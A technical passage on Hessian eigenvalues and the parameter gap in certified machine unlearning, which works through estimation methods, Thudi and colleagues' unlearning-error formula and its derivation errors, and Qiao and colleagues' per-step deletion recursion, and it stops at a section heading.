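The largest eigenvalue also converts a parameter gap into a loss gap. At the retrained weights r the gradient is zero, so the Taylor expansion of the retained-set loss around r starts with the quadratic term, and

L(u) − L(r) ≤ ½β‖u − r‖²

as long as the curvature between u and r stays below β. With eigenvalues from 0.1 to 10, a parameter gap of 0.01 raises the loss by at most about 0.0005 if it lies along the steepest direction, and by a hundredth of that along the flattest.

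Converting a loss gap into a parameter gap depends on μ, the smallest eigenvalue. A loss within 0.0005 of the minimum still allows a parameter gap of 0.1 along the flattest direction. An unlearned model can therefore closely match the retrained model's loss while its parameters are farther from the retrained model's than its certificate allows.

Methods that keep only the largest eigenvalues can leave part of the parameter gap uncorrected. Schioppa and colleagues use Arnoldi iteration, which is related to the Lanczos method described below, to find the dominant eigenvectors once and then invert the Hessian on those directions alone. They justify leaving out the rest by showing that an error of size e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds only ½e²λ to the quadratic objective. In 2021 this made influence estimates 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than with LiSSA and let them use models with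 up to 300 million weights. But an unlearning update built this way would not move the weights in the directions it leaves out, so any distance between t and r in those directions would remain.

Noise is different, because it affects all directions at once. If a certificate adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, the expected increase in a quadratic loss is

½σ² · (sum of the eigenvalues)

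For d weights, the trace is at most dβ, but it can be far smaller. A model with a million weights, ten eigenvalues of 10 and all others equal to 0.0001 has a trace of about 200. Noise with σ = 0.01 raises its expected loss by 0.01, while a bound using only β would be 500. Small eigenvalues reduce the loss added by a given amount of noise, but they also require more noise, because σ is proportional to the bound on the parameter gap, which grows as μ shrinks.

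### Measuring a Hessian that is too large to store

All these quantities can be estimated without ever writing down the Hessian, because software can multiply it by a vector v directly. One method computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the result again. Another compares gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + hv) − ∇L(w − hv)) / 2h

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses the two-point method, which takes about as much computation as two gradients. The 38 conjugate gradient iterations in the example therefore take about as much computation as 76 gradient descent steps, still far fewer than 345. If the distance h between the two points is too large, the curvature changes between them, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference. For 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev recommend an h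 of about 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error of order 10⁻⁵. For the 16-bit format common in training large models, the best h is about 0.1 and the error is of order 0.01, which would hide any eigenvalue much smaller than that.

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by starting with a random vector v, multiplying it by the Hessian H, rescaling it to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication stretches v most along the direction of greatest curvature, so v turns towards that direction. The estimate at each stage is vᵀHv, as in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026). For the bowl with curvatures 10 and 1, starting from equal components, the first three estimates are 5.5, 9.91 and 9.9991.

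Power iteration works well when one eigenvalue clearly exceeds the others in absolute value. If the most negative eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, power iteration finds that one instead of the largest eigenvalue. Nearly equal eigenvalues also cause problems. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model whose top eigenvectors at consecutive training steps were 74 to 88 degrees apart because several nearly equal eigenvalues kept changing order.

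 A power iteration that began each time from the previous answer averaged over the cluster and underestimated how far the largest eigenvalue exceeded 2/η.

For a certificate, these estimates err in the wrong direction. For any unit vector v, vᵀHv lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, so a calculation stopped before it converges underestimates β and overestimates μ. A bound needs a β guaranteed to be at least the largest eigenvalue and a μ guaranteed to be at most the smallest. The estimates also describe the Hessian at one set of weights, while most of the theorems need limits that hold over a whole region.

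Lanczos iteration extracts more information from the same Hessian-vector products by projecting the Hessian onto the span of v, Hv, H²v and so on, instead of using only the latest vector. After k steps, this gives a k × k matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the full Hessian.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, extend this to the whole spectrum. They run 90 Lanczos steps from a random vector and place a narrow bell curve at each eigenvalue of the resulting small matrix. Each curve's height depends on how strongly the corresponding eigenvector overlaps with the starting vector. Averaging over several starting vectors estimates the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues. On a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to check exactly, the estimated and true smoothed distributions were almost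 identical.

However, the bell curves have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the plot cannot distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.0001 from one of zero or −0.0001, and the Newton bound depends on that difference. The method shows that a network has many nearly flat directions, but it does not give a usable μ.

The trace is easier to estimate. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the average of vᵀHv equals the trace, so a data holder can estimate how much added noise raises the loss from a modest number of Hessian-vector products.

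### The spectra of trained networks

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed full Hessian spectra for networks with a few thousand weights in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. Most eigenvalues formed a bulk near zero, and a few outliers were much larger. When they trained networks to separate 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters. Making the network larger added eigenvalues to the bulk but left the outliers largely unchanged. A few small negative eigenvalues remained even after training had stopped making progress.

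They explain the pattern by splitting the Hessian into two parts. For a network with a single output f and a loss ℓ, each example contributes

ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

The first term, the Gauss–Newton part, has curvature in only one direction per example, so with d weights and n examples, at least d − n of its eigenvalues are zero. Examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients, which concentrates the curvature in a few directions. The second term comes from the curvature of the network itself and can be negative, but it shrinks as the network fits each example. A model with more weights than examples therefore has little or no curvature in most directions unless a penalty adds some.

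Larger image networks have the same structure. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) traces the outliers to the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian and most of the bulk to the rest. Ghorbani and colleagues found that over 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero for almost all of training. In one trained network without batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network), the eigenvalues near zero still accounted for almost half the total absolute curvature.

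Negative curvature was also more substantial than in the small networks. At the end of training on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues added up to almost as much in magnitude as the positive ones, 0.434 against 0.449. The trace there is close to zero, so the formula for added noise predicts almost no increase in loss. Rises in some directions cancel falls in others, so this prediction does not mean that the noisy model is close to a minimum.

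Ghorbani and colleagues also compared two versions of a network that differed only in how they computed batch-normalisation statistics. The two networks' largest eigenvalues were about the same, but one network trained much more slowly. In the slower network, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the condition-number argument would suggest.

Deleting data can change the largest eigenvalue. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the eigenvalues for linear networks and find that, with squared loss, the sharpness of the solution depends directly on the largest class's share of the examples. Their predictions held up fairly well in most tests with more realistic networks. If a forget set consists mainly of examples from small classes, removing it raises the largest class's share, so a β measured before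 the deletion may no longer apply.

### The edge of stability

The largest eigenvalue of a trained network also depends on how it was trained. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step. The largest eigenvalue tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This is the threshold above which gradient descent on a quadratic would diverge. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, but the loss kept falling, though unevenly, and the largest eigenvalue stayed at or just above 2/η. They call this the edge of stability.

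After the step size was reduced from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the largest eigenvalue rose again until it reached the new limit. With extremely small steps it could rise much further, and in one image network it went from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. In these experiments, β at the end of training therefore depends as much on the learning rate as on the data.

The edge of stability also shows that a second-order Taylor expansion can be inaccurate. A quadratic with the measured curvature predicts that training will diverge, but it doesn't, so the curvature must change appreciably over the distances that the weights move in the steepest direction. This change is the concern when judging a Newton step from such a point, and it is described by M rather than β.

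The pattern is less regular outside full-batch training. With stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch at each step, the largest eigenvalue depends on the step size and batch size but does not settle at 2/η. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it typically drops near the end of training. Ghorbani and colleagues saw the large eigenvalues shrink after a cut in the learning rate, the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues found.

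### Measurements on language models

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain why Hessian eigenvalues are rarely measured for language models. Fast implementations of attention often lack the second derivatives needed for exact Hessian-vector products, and eigenvalue solvers can take hundreds of iterations or fail to converge. Their alternative, critical sharpness, needs only five or six evaluations of the loss. They increase the step size along the training update until the loss starts to rise, then divide 2 by that step size.

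Using saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, they found that critical sharpness fell early in training, then rose for the rest of training as the learning rate declined. This matches the pattern Cohen and colleagues found in small networks. But critical sharpness cannot serve as β in a bound. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, it is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the largest eigenvalue and equals it only when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

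The optimiser Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its stability depends on the eigenvalues of a rescaled Hessian. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, the limit is about 19 times higher than 2/η. For a model trained with Adam, the learning rate therefore gives little information about the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian, which is the one in the unlearning bounds.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computes the true largest eigenvalue throughout the training of Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million weights, and finds that a low-compute estimate based on perturbing the weights follows it closely. Granziol and Juarev ran Lanczos iteration on much larger models. In Pythia-160M, they found clear outliers when h was between 0.0001 and 0.001. With h at 0.00001 or 0.01, the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a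 random matrix, so a poor choice of h can hide the eigenvalues being measured. Using 30 times as much data made little difference.

They also tested a common shortcut that ignores curvature between layers. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the shortcut gave Hessian products with an average relative error of 94 per cent. Inverting such an approximation can produce a step quite unlike the Newton step, even if the solver is exact.

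Granziol and Juarev's largest test ran ten Lanczos steps on OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, using short passages of Wikipedia text, and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They call the result only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. A model need not be at a minimum of the loss on text it never saw. But if the retained-set loss also has negative eigenvalues, no positive μ exists at those weights, and the bounds that divide by μ do not apply.

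## Estimating the gap from the path of SGD

Even when no positive μ exists, the data holder knows the path the weights took during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moved them in many small steps, each against the gradient of one batch's average loss. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues write the trained weights in terms of these steps and use the result to estimate the parameter gap that will remain after an edit that takes little compute.

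### Two steps, then many

From here on, t counts training steps, w₀ is the starting weights and wₜ is the weights after t steps. Let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch i, both taken at w₀, and let η be the learning rate. The first step is

w₁ = w₀ − ηg₀

The second step uses the gradient of batch 1 at w₁, not at w₀. By a Taylor expansion, this gradient is about g₁ − ηH₁g₀, so

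w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₀ + g₁) + η²H₁g₀

Swapping the order of the batches leaves the sum g₀ + g₁ unchanged but turns the Hessian term into η²H₀g₁.

Suppose a model has one weight, starting at w₀ = 0, and η = 0.1. Example A has loss ½(w−1)² and example B has loss 5w²/2. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to 0.05, while training on B and then A leaves it at 0.1. Training on B alone leaves it at 0. To remove A, we can add η times its gradient at w₀, a change of −0.1. This gives 0 if A came last, but −0.05 if A came first. The error of −0.05 is the Hessian term, 0.1² × 5 × (−1), where 5 is B's Hessian and −1 is A's gradient at w₀.

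Over t steps the expansion becomes

wₜ ≈ w₀ − η(g₀ + … + gₜ₋₁) + f(1) + … + f(t−1)

f(i) = −ηHᵢ · (−η(g₀ + … + gᵢ₋₁) + f(1) + … + f(i−1))

Each f(i) corrects step i for the distance the weights had already moved from w₀.

Single-gradient unlearning removes the forgotten example from the sum of gradients and leaves the f terms alone. If training ran for E epochs (passes through the data) with batches of b examples, the forgotten example's gradient appears E times with weight η/b. The edit is therefore

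u = wₜ + (ηE/b) · (gradient of the forgotten example's loss at w₀)

Single-gradient unlearning takes one gradient computation. Removing the example's effect from the f terms as well would take far more. For the largest term alone, Thudi and colleagues count t − 1 Hessian-vector products, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, for a total of about 1/b of the computation used in training. Methods that use the Hessian to track a deletion at every step require computation of this kind. Single-gradient unlearning skips it, and the unlearning error estimates the effect of the example that remains in the f terms.

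### The unlearning error

Multiplying out the f terms gives a series in η², η³ and higher powers. Thudi and colleagues keep only the η² part, because η is usually 0.1 or less:

η² · Σᵢ Hᵢ(g₀ + … + gᵢ₋₁)

They then assume that the gradients build up evenly over training and replace the sum in brackets with i(wₜ − w₀)/t. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its top singular value, so each Hessian contributes at most that value times i‖wₜ − w₀‖/t. Adding up i from 1 to t − 1 gives (t² − t)/2. Using the largest singular value over all batches would give a loose result, so they use the average, σ_avg, and define the unlearning error as

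e = η² · (‖wₜ − w₀‖/t) · σ_avg · (t² − t)/2

For η = 0.01, t = 1,000, a distance of 5 between the first and last weights, and σ_avg = 20,

e = 0.0001 × 0.005 × 20 × 499,500 ≈ 5.0

The data holder can compute e before any deletion request arrives, using the starting weights, the final weights and the top singular value measured every few steps. The formula correctly gives zero for a single step or for a loss without curvature, since adding back the gradient is exact in both cases.

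### Checking the derivation

The paper describes the top singular value as the square root of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. But a Hessian is symmetric, so its top singular value is its largest absolute eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 400, a reader who follows the paper's wording would enter 20 into the formula and get an e 20 times too small.

A factor of 1/η also appears to be missing. To first order, the weight change is −η times the sum of the gradients, so the sum of the gradients is the weight change divided by −η. The derivation substitutes the weight change itself and keeps η² in front. With the missing factor restored, the estimate is

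η · σ_avg · ((t−1)/2) · ‖wₜ − w₀‖

which is about 500 in the example instead of 5.

We can confirm this without the algebra. If we double the loss and halve the learning rate, SGD takes exactly the same steps, so the parameter gap can't change. But σ_avg doubles and η² falls to a quarter, so e halves, while the version with the restored factor stays the same. Therefore, e can rank two models wrongly if they were trained with different learning rates.

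An estimated error of 500 for a model whose weights moved only 5 suggests another problem, which is that the estimate leaves out terms beyond η². Suppose one weight starts at distance 1 from its minimum, with curvature 20, η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps. Each step removes 20 per cent of the remaining distance, so the weight moves by 1 in total. The sum of gradients gives a movement of 200. The η² term subtracts 19,980, and the η³ term adds about 1.3 million.

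In general, the k-th term grows like (ησt)ᵏ/k!, where σ is the typical top singular value. Truncating the series early is safe only if ησt is small, and here it is 200. A small η is not enough, because each extra power of η comes with another factor of curvature and another sum over the steps. In ordinary training, ησt tends to be even larger. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) found that in small image networks trained with SGD, the average curvature of a batch's loss along its own gradient rises to about 2/η and stays there. The top singular value is at least as large as the curvature in any direction, so ησ is then typically 2 or more at every step.

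The formula is also wrong for a deletion because it estimates the η² term for all the training data, while the gap depends on the part that involves the forgotten examples. By the count above, a batch that SGD used once appears in t − 1 of the t(t−1)/2 products, or 0.2 per cent of them when t is 1,000. Including all the products makes e too large, while dropping 1/η makes it too small. These errors may partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

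A small example shows that e can fall well below the true gap. Nine retained examples each have loss ½w², and the forgotten example has loss ½(w−1)². Training starts at w = 0 and uses all ten examples at every step, with η = 0.1. Retraining without the forgotten example leaves w at 0.

| Steps | Trained weight | After single-gradient unlearning | True gap | e | e with 1/η restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
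| 2 | 0.019 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.065 | −0.035 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.100 | −0.900 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.495 |

After two steps, ησt is 0.2 and the corrected formula is accurate. After 100 steps, the edit leaves the weight nine times as far from the retrained weight as it was before unlearning. The edit adds up the forgotten example's effect over all 100 steps but ignores how the retained examples counteract it. The true gap is 18 times e, and even the corrected formula underestimates it. A data holder who used e to set the noise for a certificate would add only 1/18 of the noise needed.

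The unlearning error is therefore a proxy for the parameter gap, not an upper bound on it. Its usefulness as a proxy has to be tested experimentally.

### How closely e follows the true gap

Thudi and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, took the weights at that point as w₀, and trained for t more steps. To get the retrained model, they went back to w₀ and repeated the t steps without the first batch. They used the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the small language model DistilBERT on IMDb film reviews. The Pearson correlation between e and the true gap equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line.

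| What varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, from an untrained network | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
| Number of steps, after 80 epochs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of a training penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Strength of a training penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of a training penalty | DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.998 |
| Architecture, batch size, prior training and penalty | both image models, CIFAR-10 | 0.903 |
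| Architecture, batch size, prior training and penalty | both image models, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 |

The last two rows cover 160 training setups and are the most informative. When only the number of steps varies, any quantity that grows steadily during training will correlate with a gap that also grows. When only the penalty varies, t and η are fixed, and σ_avg stayed almost unchanged where the paper tracked it, so e is close to a constant times the distance the weights travelled. The correlations of 0.81 to 0.998 are therefore good evidence that models whose weights travel farther are harder to unlearn from, but they provide little evidence about whether curvature matters in the way the formula implies.

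Even when e is highly correlated with the true gap, it can be much larger. For DistilBERT trained without the penalty, e was 85.10 and the gap was 4.35. A data holder couldn't correct e by dividing it by a constant, because the ratio of e to the gap was between 19 and 21 only for the four weakest settings and fell to about 5 at the strongest. Between the two strongest settings, e dropped from 5.60 to 2.57 while the gap rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.48.

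The edit in these tests also differs from the one in the derivation because it adds back the removed batch's gradient at the final weights instead of at w₀. If the network fits the batch well, that gradient is small and the edit changes little, so the measured gap is close to the distance between two training runs that differ by one batch. In that case, e would measure how sensitive training is to its data more than what single-gradient unlearning fails to remove. Results for another edit, amnesiac unlearning, fit this reading. It records every training update and adds back those that involved the forgotten data, and over 104 setups its gap correlated with e at 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100.

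The choice of weights matters for the theory too. Thudi and colleagues prove that the probability densities of the unlearned and retrained weights differ by at most a constant times the average gap, if both carry the same random noise. The proof requires an edit that depends only on w₀ and the order of the data. They point out that amnesiac unlearning breaks this condition because it uses gradients from later weights, but the edit in their own tests breaks it as well. The theorem also bounds the difference in densities rather than probabilities, so it doesn't supply the δ of a certificate. Getting δ would require multiplying the bound by the volume of the region where the weights might lie, which is enormous for a model with many weights.

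All of these runs used a constant learning rate, without momentum or data augmentation, because the derivation assumes plain SGD. This lowered the image models' accuracy, with ResNet-18 reaching about 77 per cent on CIFAR-10 compared with 93 per cent for the original implementation. Large language models are usually trained with Adam and a changing learning rate, and the formula does not cover either.

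### Training so that the weights travel less

Apart from η, the formula has three quantities that a data holder might try to reduce. Taking fewer steps reduces e but leaves a less accurate model. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not help consistently and often made e larger. For ResNet-18 after 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, a penalty of 0.01 raised e from 161 to 421. Such a penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which may be far from w₀. Thudi and colleagues also tried a penalty meant to lower σ_avg and saw no benefit.

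The standard deviation loss worked better. It is the usual cross-entropy loss plus γ times the standard deviation of the model's outputs for each example. The idea is that an untrained classifier gives similar outputs for every class, so if the best outputs are also close together, the weights don't have to travel as far.

For a linear classifier with two outputs and one training example, we can work out the effect exactly. The standard deviation is half the difference s between the outputs, so the loss is

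ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) + γs/2

Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as s grows, so no finite weights minimize it. With the penalty and γ between 0 and 1, the best difference is s = ln(2/γ − 1), which is 2.94 at γ = 0.1 and 1.10 at γ = 0.5. For an input of length 1 and equal starting outputs, the smallest weight change that produces this difference has length s/√2, or 2.08 and 0.78 respectively. The penalty also makes the model less confident, limiting the probability it assigns to the correct class to 95 per cent at γ = 0.1 and 75 per cent at γ = 0.5.

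On real networks, the loss shortened the distance travelled, as intended. The average top singular value oscillated early on but was otherwise unchanged, so the reduction in e came from the shorter distance rather than flatter curvature. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after 10 epochs of prior training.

| γ | ResNet-18: e | Accuracy | VGG-19: e | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.5 | 77.1% | 141.7 | 77.7% |
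| 1 | 101.8 | 74.5% | 123.2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 98.3 | 73.2% | 113.3 | 77.2% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 34.7% | 27.9 | 31.2% |

A moderate penalty lowered e by 20 to 26 per cent, and the large reductions came only with models too inaccurate to use. For a VGG-19 trained from scratch, γ = 1 even raised e from 161 to 349. The penalty worked much better on DistilBERT, where one setting cut e from 85.10 to 8.91 and the true gap from 4.35 to 0.57, with accuracy almost unchanged at 92.1 per cent. Thudi and colleagues do not explain the difference. DistilBERT started from pre-trained weights, so it may have had less to learn.

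The top singular value may still be worth reducing by other means. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) studies a different update, but reports that a smaller top eigenvalue helps reduce that update's approximation error, and that the error grows very slowly when the step size is below a threshold.

Without the penalty, single-gradient unlearning roughly halved the forgotten example's membership inference score. Adding the penalty greatly reduced the parameter gap but had no consistent further effect on the score. This agrees with the correlations between gap and score that the same paper reports for amnesiac unlearning (−0.29 and −0.02).

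The score may partly explain the weak correlation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* that a small change in the mix of training and test examples given to a membership inference attack could move its measured accuracy anywhere between 0 and 1. A weak correlation with such an unstable measure is not strong evidence against the parameter gap.

### The formula in later work

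Later papers have treated the unlearning error as more than a proxy. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, extend it to pruned networks, in which a mask sets some of the weights to zero. Their "error bound" is of order

η² · t · (distance travelled by the remaining weights) · σ

where σ is the largest singular value of the Hessian among the remaining weights. They conclude that the unlearning error falls as a network becomes sparser.

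The proof repeats the substitution that loses 1/η and drops the higher powers of η, so its result, like the original, is not a bound. It also treats each singular value as if it belonged to one weight, although singular directions usually mix many weights. This second error is easy to fix by deleting the Hessian's rows and columns for the pruned weights, which cannot increase its top singular value at a given point. The distance is harder to fix because, although removing weights from a fixed path shortens it, a pruned network trains along a different path, and its remaining weights may travel farther.

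Jia and colleagues found that pruning brought several approximate methods closer to retraining. But they measured accuracy and membership inference rather than the parameter gap, and some of the largest gains were for fine-tuning on the retained set, a method the formula does not describe. Pruning before unlearning may well be good advice, but the formula is not evidence for it.

Xiao and colleagues question another assumption, that the mask stays the same after deletion. When they deleted 5 per cent of the data, then retrained and pruned a ResNet-18 again, only about 58 per cent of the pruned positions matched the original ones. They propose a procedure that also updates the mask, and they reuse the formula as an upper bound on its error, replacing the distance travelled with the size of the remaining weights.

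Their derivation also has a slip. As printed, the recursion for the omitted terms starts at zero and multiplies the previous term at each step, so every term is zero. The sum of gradients should be inside the recursion but reappears only in the next formula. Their evidence is also hard to reconcile with the bound. The size of the remaining weights tends to fall as more of them become zero, so the bound should usually fall too. Yet for five of the six unlearning methods they tested, the divergence from a retrained and repruned model was higher at 95 per cent sparsity than at 40 per cent. They take this as confirmation that the error depends on sparsity, although Jia and colleagues derived a dependence in the opposite direction.

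### Can closeness in weights prove anything?

Soon after *Unrolling SGD*, its lead author argued against using the parameter gap as a definition of unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different batches can produce nearly the same gradient. A data holder can therefore take the record of a training run, replace each batch that contains the example to be forgotten with one that doesn't, and end up with practically the same weights. The altered record describes training without the example, so the data holder can claim to have unlearned it without changing the model.

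They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, not of the weights themselves, so an auditor would have to check the procedure. This is a strong objection to offering a small gap as proof to an outsider, but a much weaker one to an honest data holder using the gap to choose an update or set the noise. Certified unlearning already compares the output distributions of two procedures, so the objection does not invalidate its definition, though an outsider still has to trust that the data holder ran the procedure as stated.

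The order of training is a problem even for an honest data holder. In the example with A and B, the same edit was exact for only one of the two orders. Adding the same vector to two different models doesn't change the difference between them, so if retraining has a single end point, the edit can reach it from at most one of the two.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that gradient ascent can increase the difference between models trained on the same data in different orders. They consider linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models are trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then put through the same gradient ascent procedure, which increases the loss on the forget set. Each step multiplies the difference between the models by I + (2η/k)XᵀX, where X holds the k forgotten inputs. Along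 any direction that the forgotten inputs span, this factor is greater than 1, so the difference grows exponentially. At 5 per cent per step, it is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. Eventually the two models' predictions differ so much that they can't both be close to the retrained model's.

The same thing happens in language models within a few steps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets with three common methods. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Forgetting was usually slowest when the forget set had come last in training.

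The result applies to methods that use only gradients on the forget set and have no access to the training history. It does not cover updates that use the retained data, such as the Newton step, or methods that store information during training. The Hessian terms in an edit based on the path of SGD contain the order-dependent information, and single-gradient unlearning omits these terms.

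## Carrying a deletion through every training step

Single-gradient unlearning adds back the forgotten example's gradient but ignores how later training steps changed the example's effect. A data holder can track those changes one step at a time with a recursion. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) derived this recursion in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find training examples that harm a model. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, by Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, uses it to remove examples on request, and adds an error bound and noise.

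### Two runs side by side

Suppose two training runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, but the second run leaves out one example. When a batch would have contained that example, the second run sums the other gradients and still divides by the original batch size b. Let wₜ be the first run's weights after t steps, vₜ the second run's, and Dₜ = vₜ − wₜ. Then D₀ = 0.

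If a batch does not contain the example, each run subtracts η times the batch gradient at its own weights. By a Taylor expansion, the two gradients differ by about HₜDₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss at wₜ. Therefore

Dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)Dₜ

If the batch does contain the example, only the first run subtracts its gradient, and D gains an extra term:

Dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)Dₜ + (η/b) · (gradient of the forgotten example's loss at wₜ)

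After the last step, adding D to the trained weights gives an estimate of the retrained weights.

In the earlier example with η = 0.1, training on A and then B left the weight at 0.05. When A is removed, D starts at 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. B has curvature 5, so the next step multiplies D by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Adding the resulting −0.05 to the trained weight gives 0, which is correct. If A comes last, D stays at −0.1 and the trained weight is 0.1, so the result is again 0. Single-gradient unlearning was right only when A came last. The recursion also evaluates each Hessian at the weights reached during training, whereas Thudi and colleagues evaluate them all at the starting weights.

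### One stored vector per example

The recursion needs only Hessian-vector products, so the data holder never has to form or invert a Hessian. Qiao and colleagues compute the final vector D for every training example in advance. When a deletion request arrives, they add that example's vector to the weights, add noise and delete the vector. This step does not use the training data.

To delete several examples, the method adds their vectors. The recursion uses the same Hessians whichever example is removed, so running it for two examples together gives exactly the sum of the two separate results. This additivity need not hold for real retraining, because training without both examples would visit different weights, with different Hessians.

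The forgotten example's own curvature also remains in Hₜ, as it does in the influence step. If training uses all examples at every step and runs to convergence, the recursion becomes a geometric series whose sum is the influence step. In the one-weight model where the forgotten example has curvature 11, the edited weight therefore ends at 0.3025 instead of 0. The recursion has an advantage when training stops before reaching a minimum, because the influence step assumes that training reached one.

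Training for E epochs on n examples in batches of b takes nE/b steps, and each step needs one Hessian-vector product per example. With d weights, preparing all the vectors takes time of order n²dE/b, and storing them takes nd numbers. Removing m examples takes time of order md. The Newton step needs storage for d² numbers, so the vectors take less space when there are more weights than training examples.

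On 1,000 MNIST images, preparation took 220 seconds for a logistic regression and 534 seconds for a convolutional neural network (CNN) with 21,840 weights. Removing 200 images one by one then took less than 0.03 seconds for either model. The reported speed-ups imply that retraining once took about 3.4 seconds, so the preparation saves time only after about 65 separate deletion requests for the logistic regression and 155 for the CNN.

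Preparing the vectors takes much more time and storage for larger models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one vector took 185 seconds to compute and 43 megabytes to store, while a full retraining took 469 seconds. At that rate, vectors for all 50,000 images would take 107 days and about 2 terabytes. Qiao and colleagues suggest storing one vector per user instead of one per example. They also warn that the vectors may leak private data, and propose that users keep their own and submit them with a deletion request.

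Hara and colleagues avoid computing the n vectors when only one quantity matters, such as the loss on a validation set. They carry that quantity's gradient backwards through the same matrices, and a single pass estimates how removing each example would change the quantity. These estimates are enough to rank examples, but the method does not produce edited weights.

### The error bound and its conditions

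Qiao and colleagues bound the parameter gap, before noise, by a quantity of order

ηGmρ^(nE/b)

Here ρ is the larger of |1 − ηλ| and |1 − ηβ|, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of any example's Hessian during training. λ may be negative. No step can stretch D by more than a factor of ρ. If λ is positive and η is below 2/(λ + β), then ρ is less than 1 and each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps. The paper summarises the result as mρⁿ, which would be far better than the Newton step's m²/n².

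The theorem requires the two runs to share their starting weights and batches, and every gradient during training must have norm at most G. The step size must also shrink geometrically, so that step t has size ηqᵗ with q below 1. This keeps the two runs within 2ηG/(1 − q) of each other. The theorem also requires q to be less than ρ, so that powers of ρ dominate the sums in the proof.

The shrinking step size undermines the exponential rate because a single ρ has to cover every step, including the last ones, where 1 − ηλ is almost 1. With η starting at 0.05, q = 0.995 and λ = 1, the factor 1 − ηλ is 0.95 at the first step, and 0.95 to the power 1,000 is about 5 × 10⁻²³. By the thousandth step the factor is 0.99967, which to the power 1,000 is 0.72. For 2,000 steps, the last factor to the power 2,000 is 0.996. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ρ approaches 1 as the number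 of steps grows.

The error need not vanish even when the theorem's conditions hold. The one-weight model meets them with these step sizes if training starts at zero, but its error settles at 0.3025 as training continues. With G = 11, the full formula in the proof gives an upper bound of about 870 on the error after 1,000 steps. The same proof gives an upper bound of about 220 on the distance between the two runs without any correction.

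There is also a gap in the proof. It replaces the Taylor error at each step with the full distance between the two runs, which is valid only if their Hessians differ by at most 1 in spectral norm. None of the conditions ensures this. Hara and colleagues keep the missing term in their bound for non-convex losses. For one deletion and a single epoch of T steps, their proof gives, in the notation used here,

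(4η²T²G²M/β) · ((1 + ηβ)^(T−1) − 1)

This bound depends on the Hessian-Lipschitz constant M, as a Taylor error should, and it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Does the bound cover non-convex losses?

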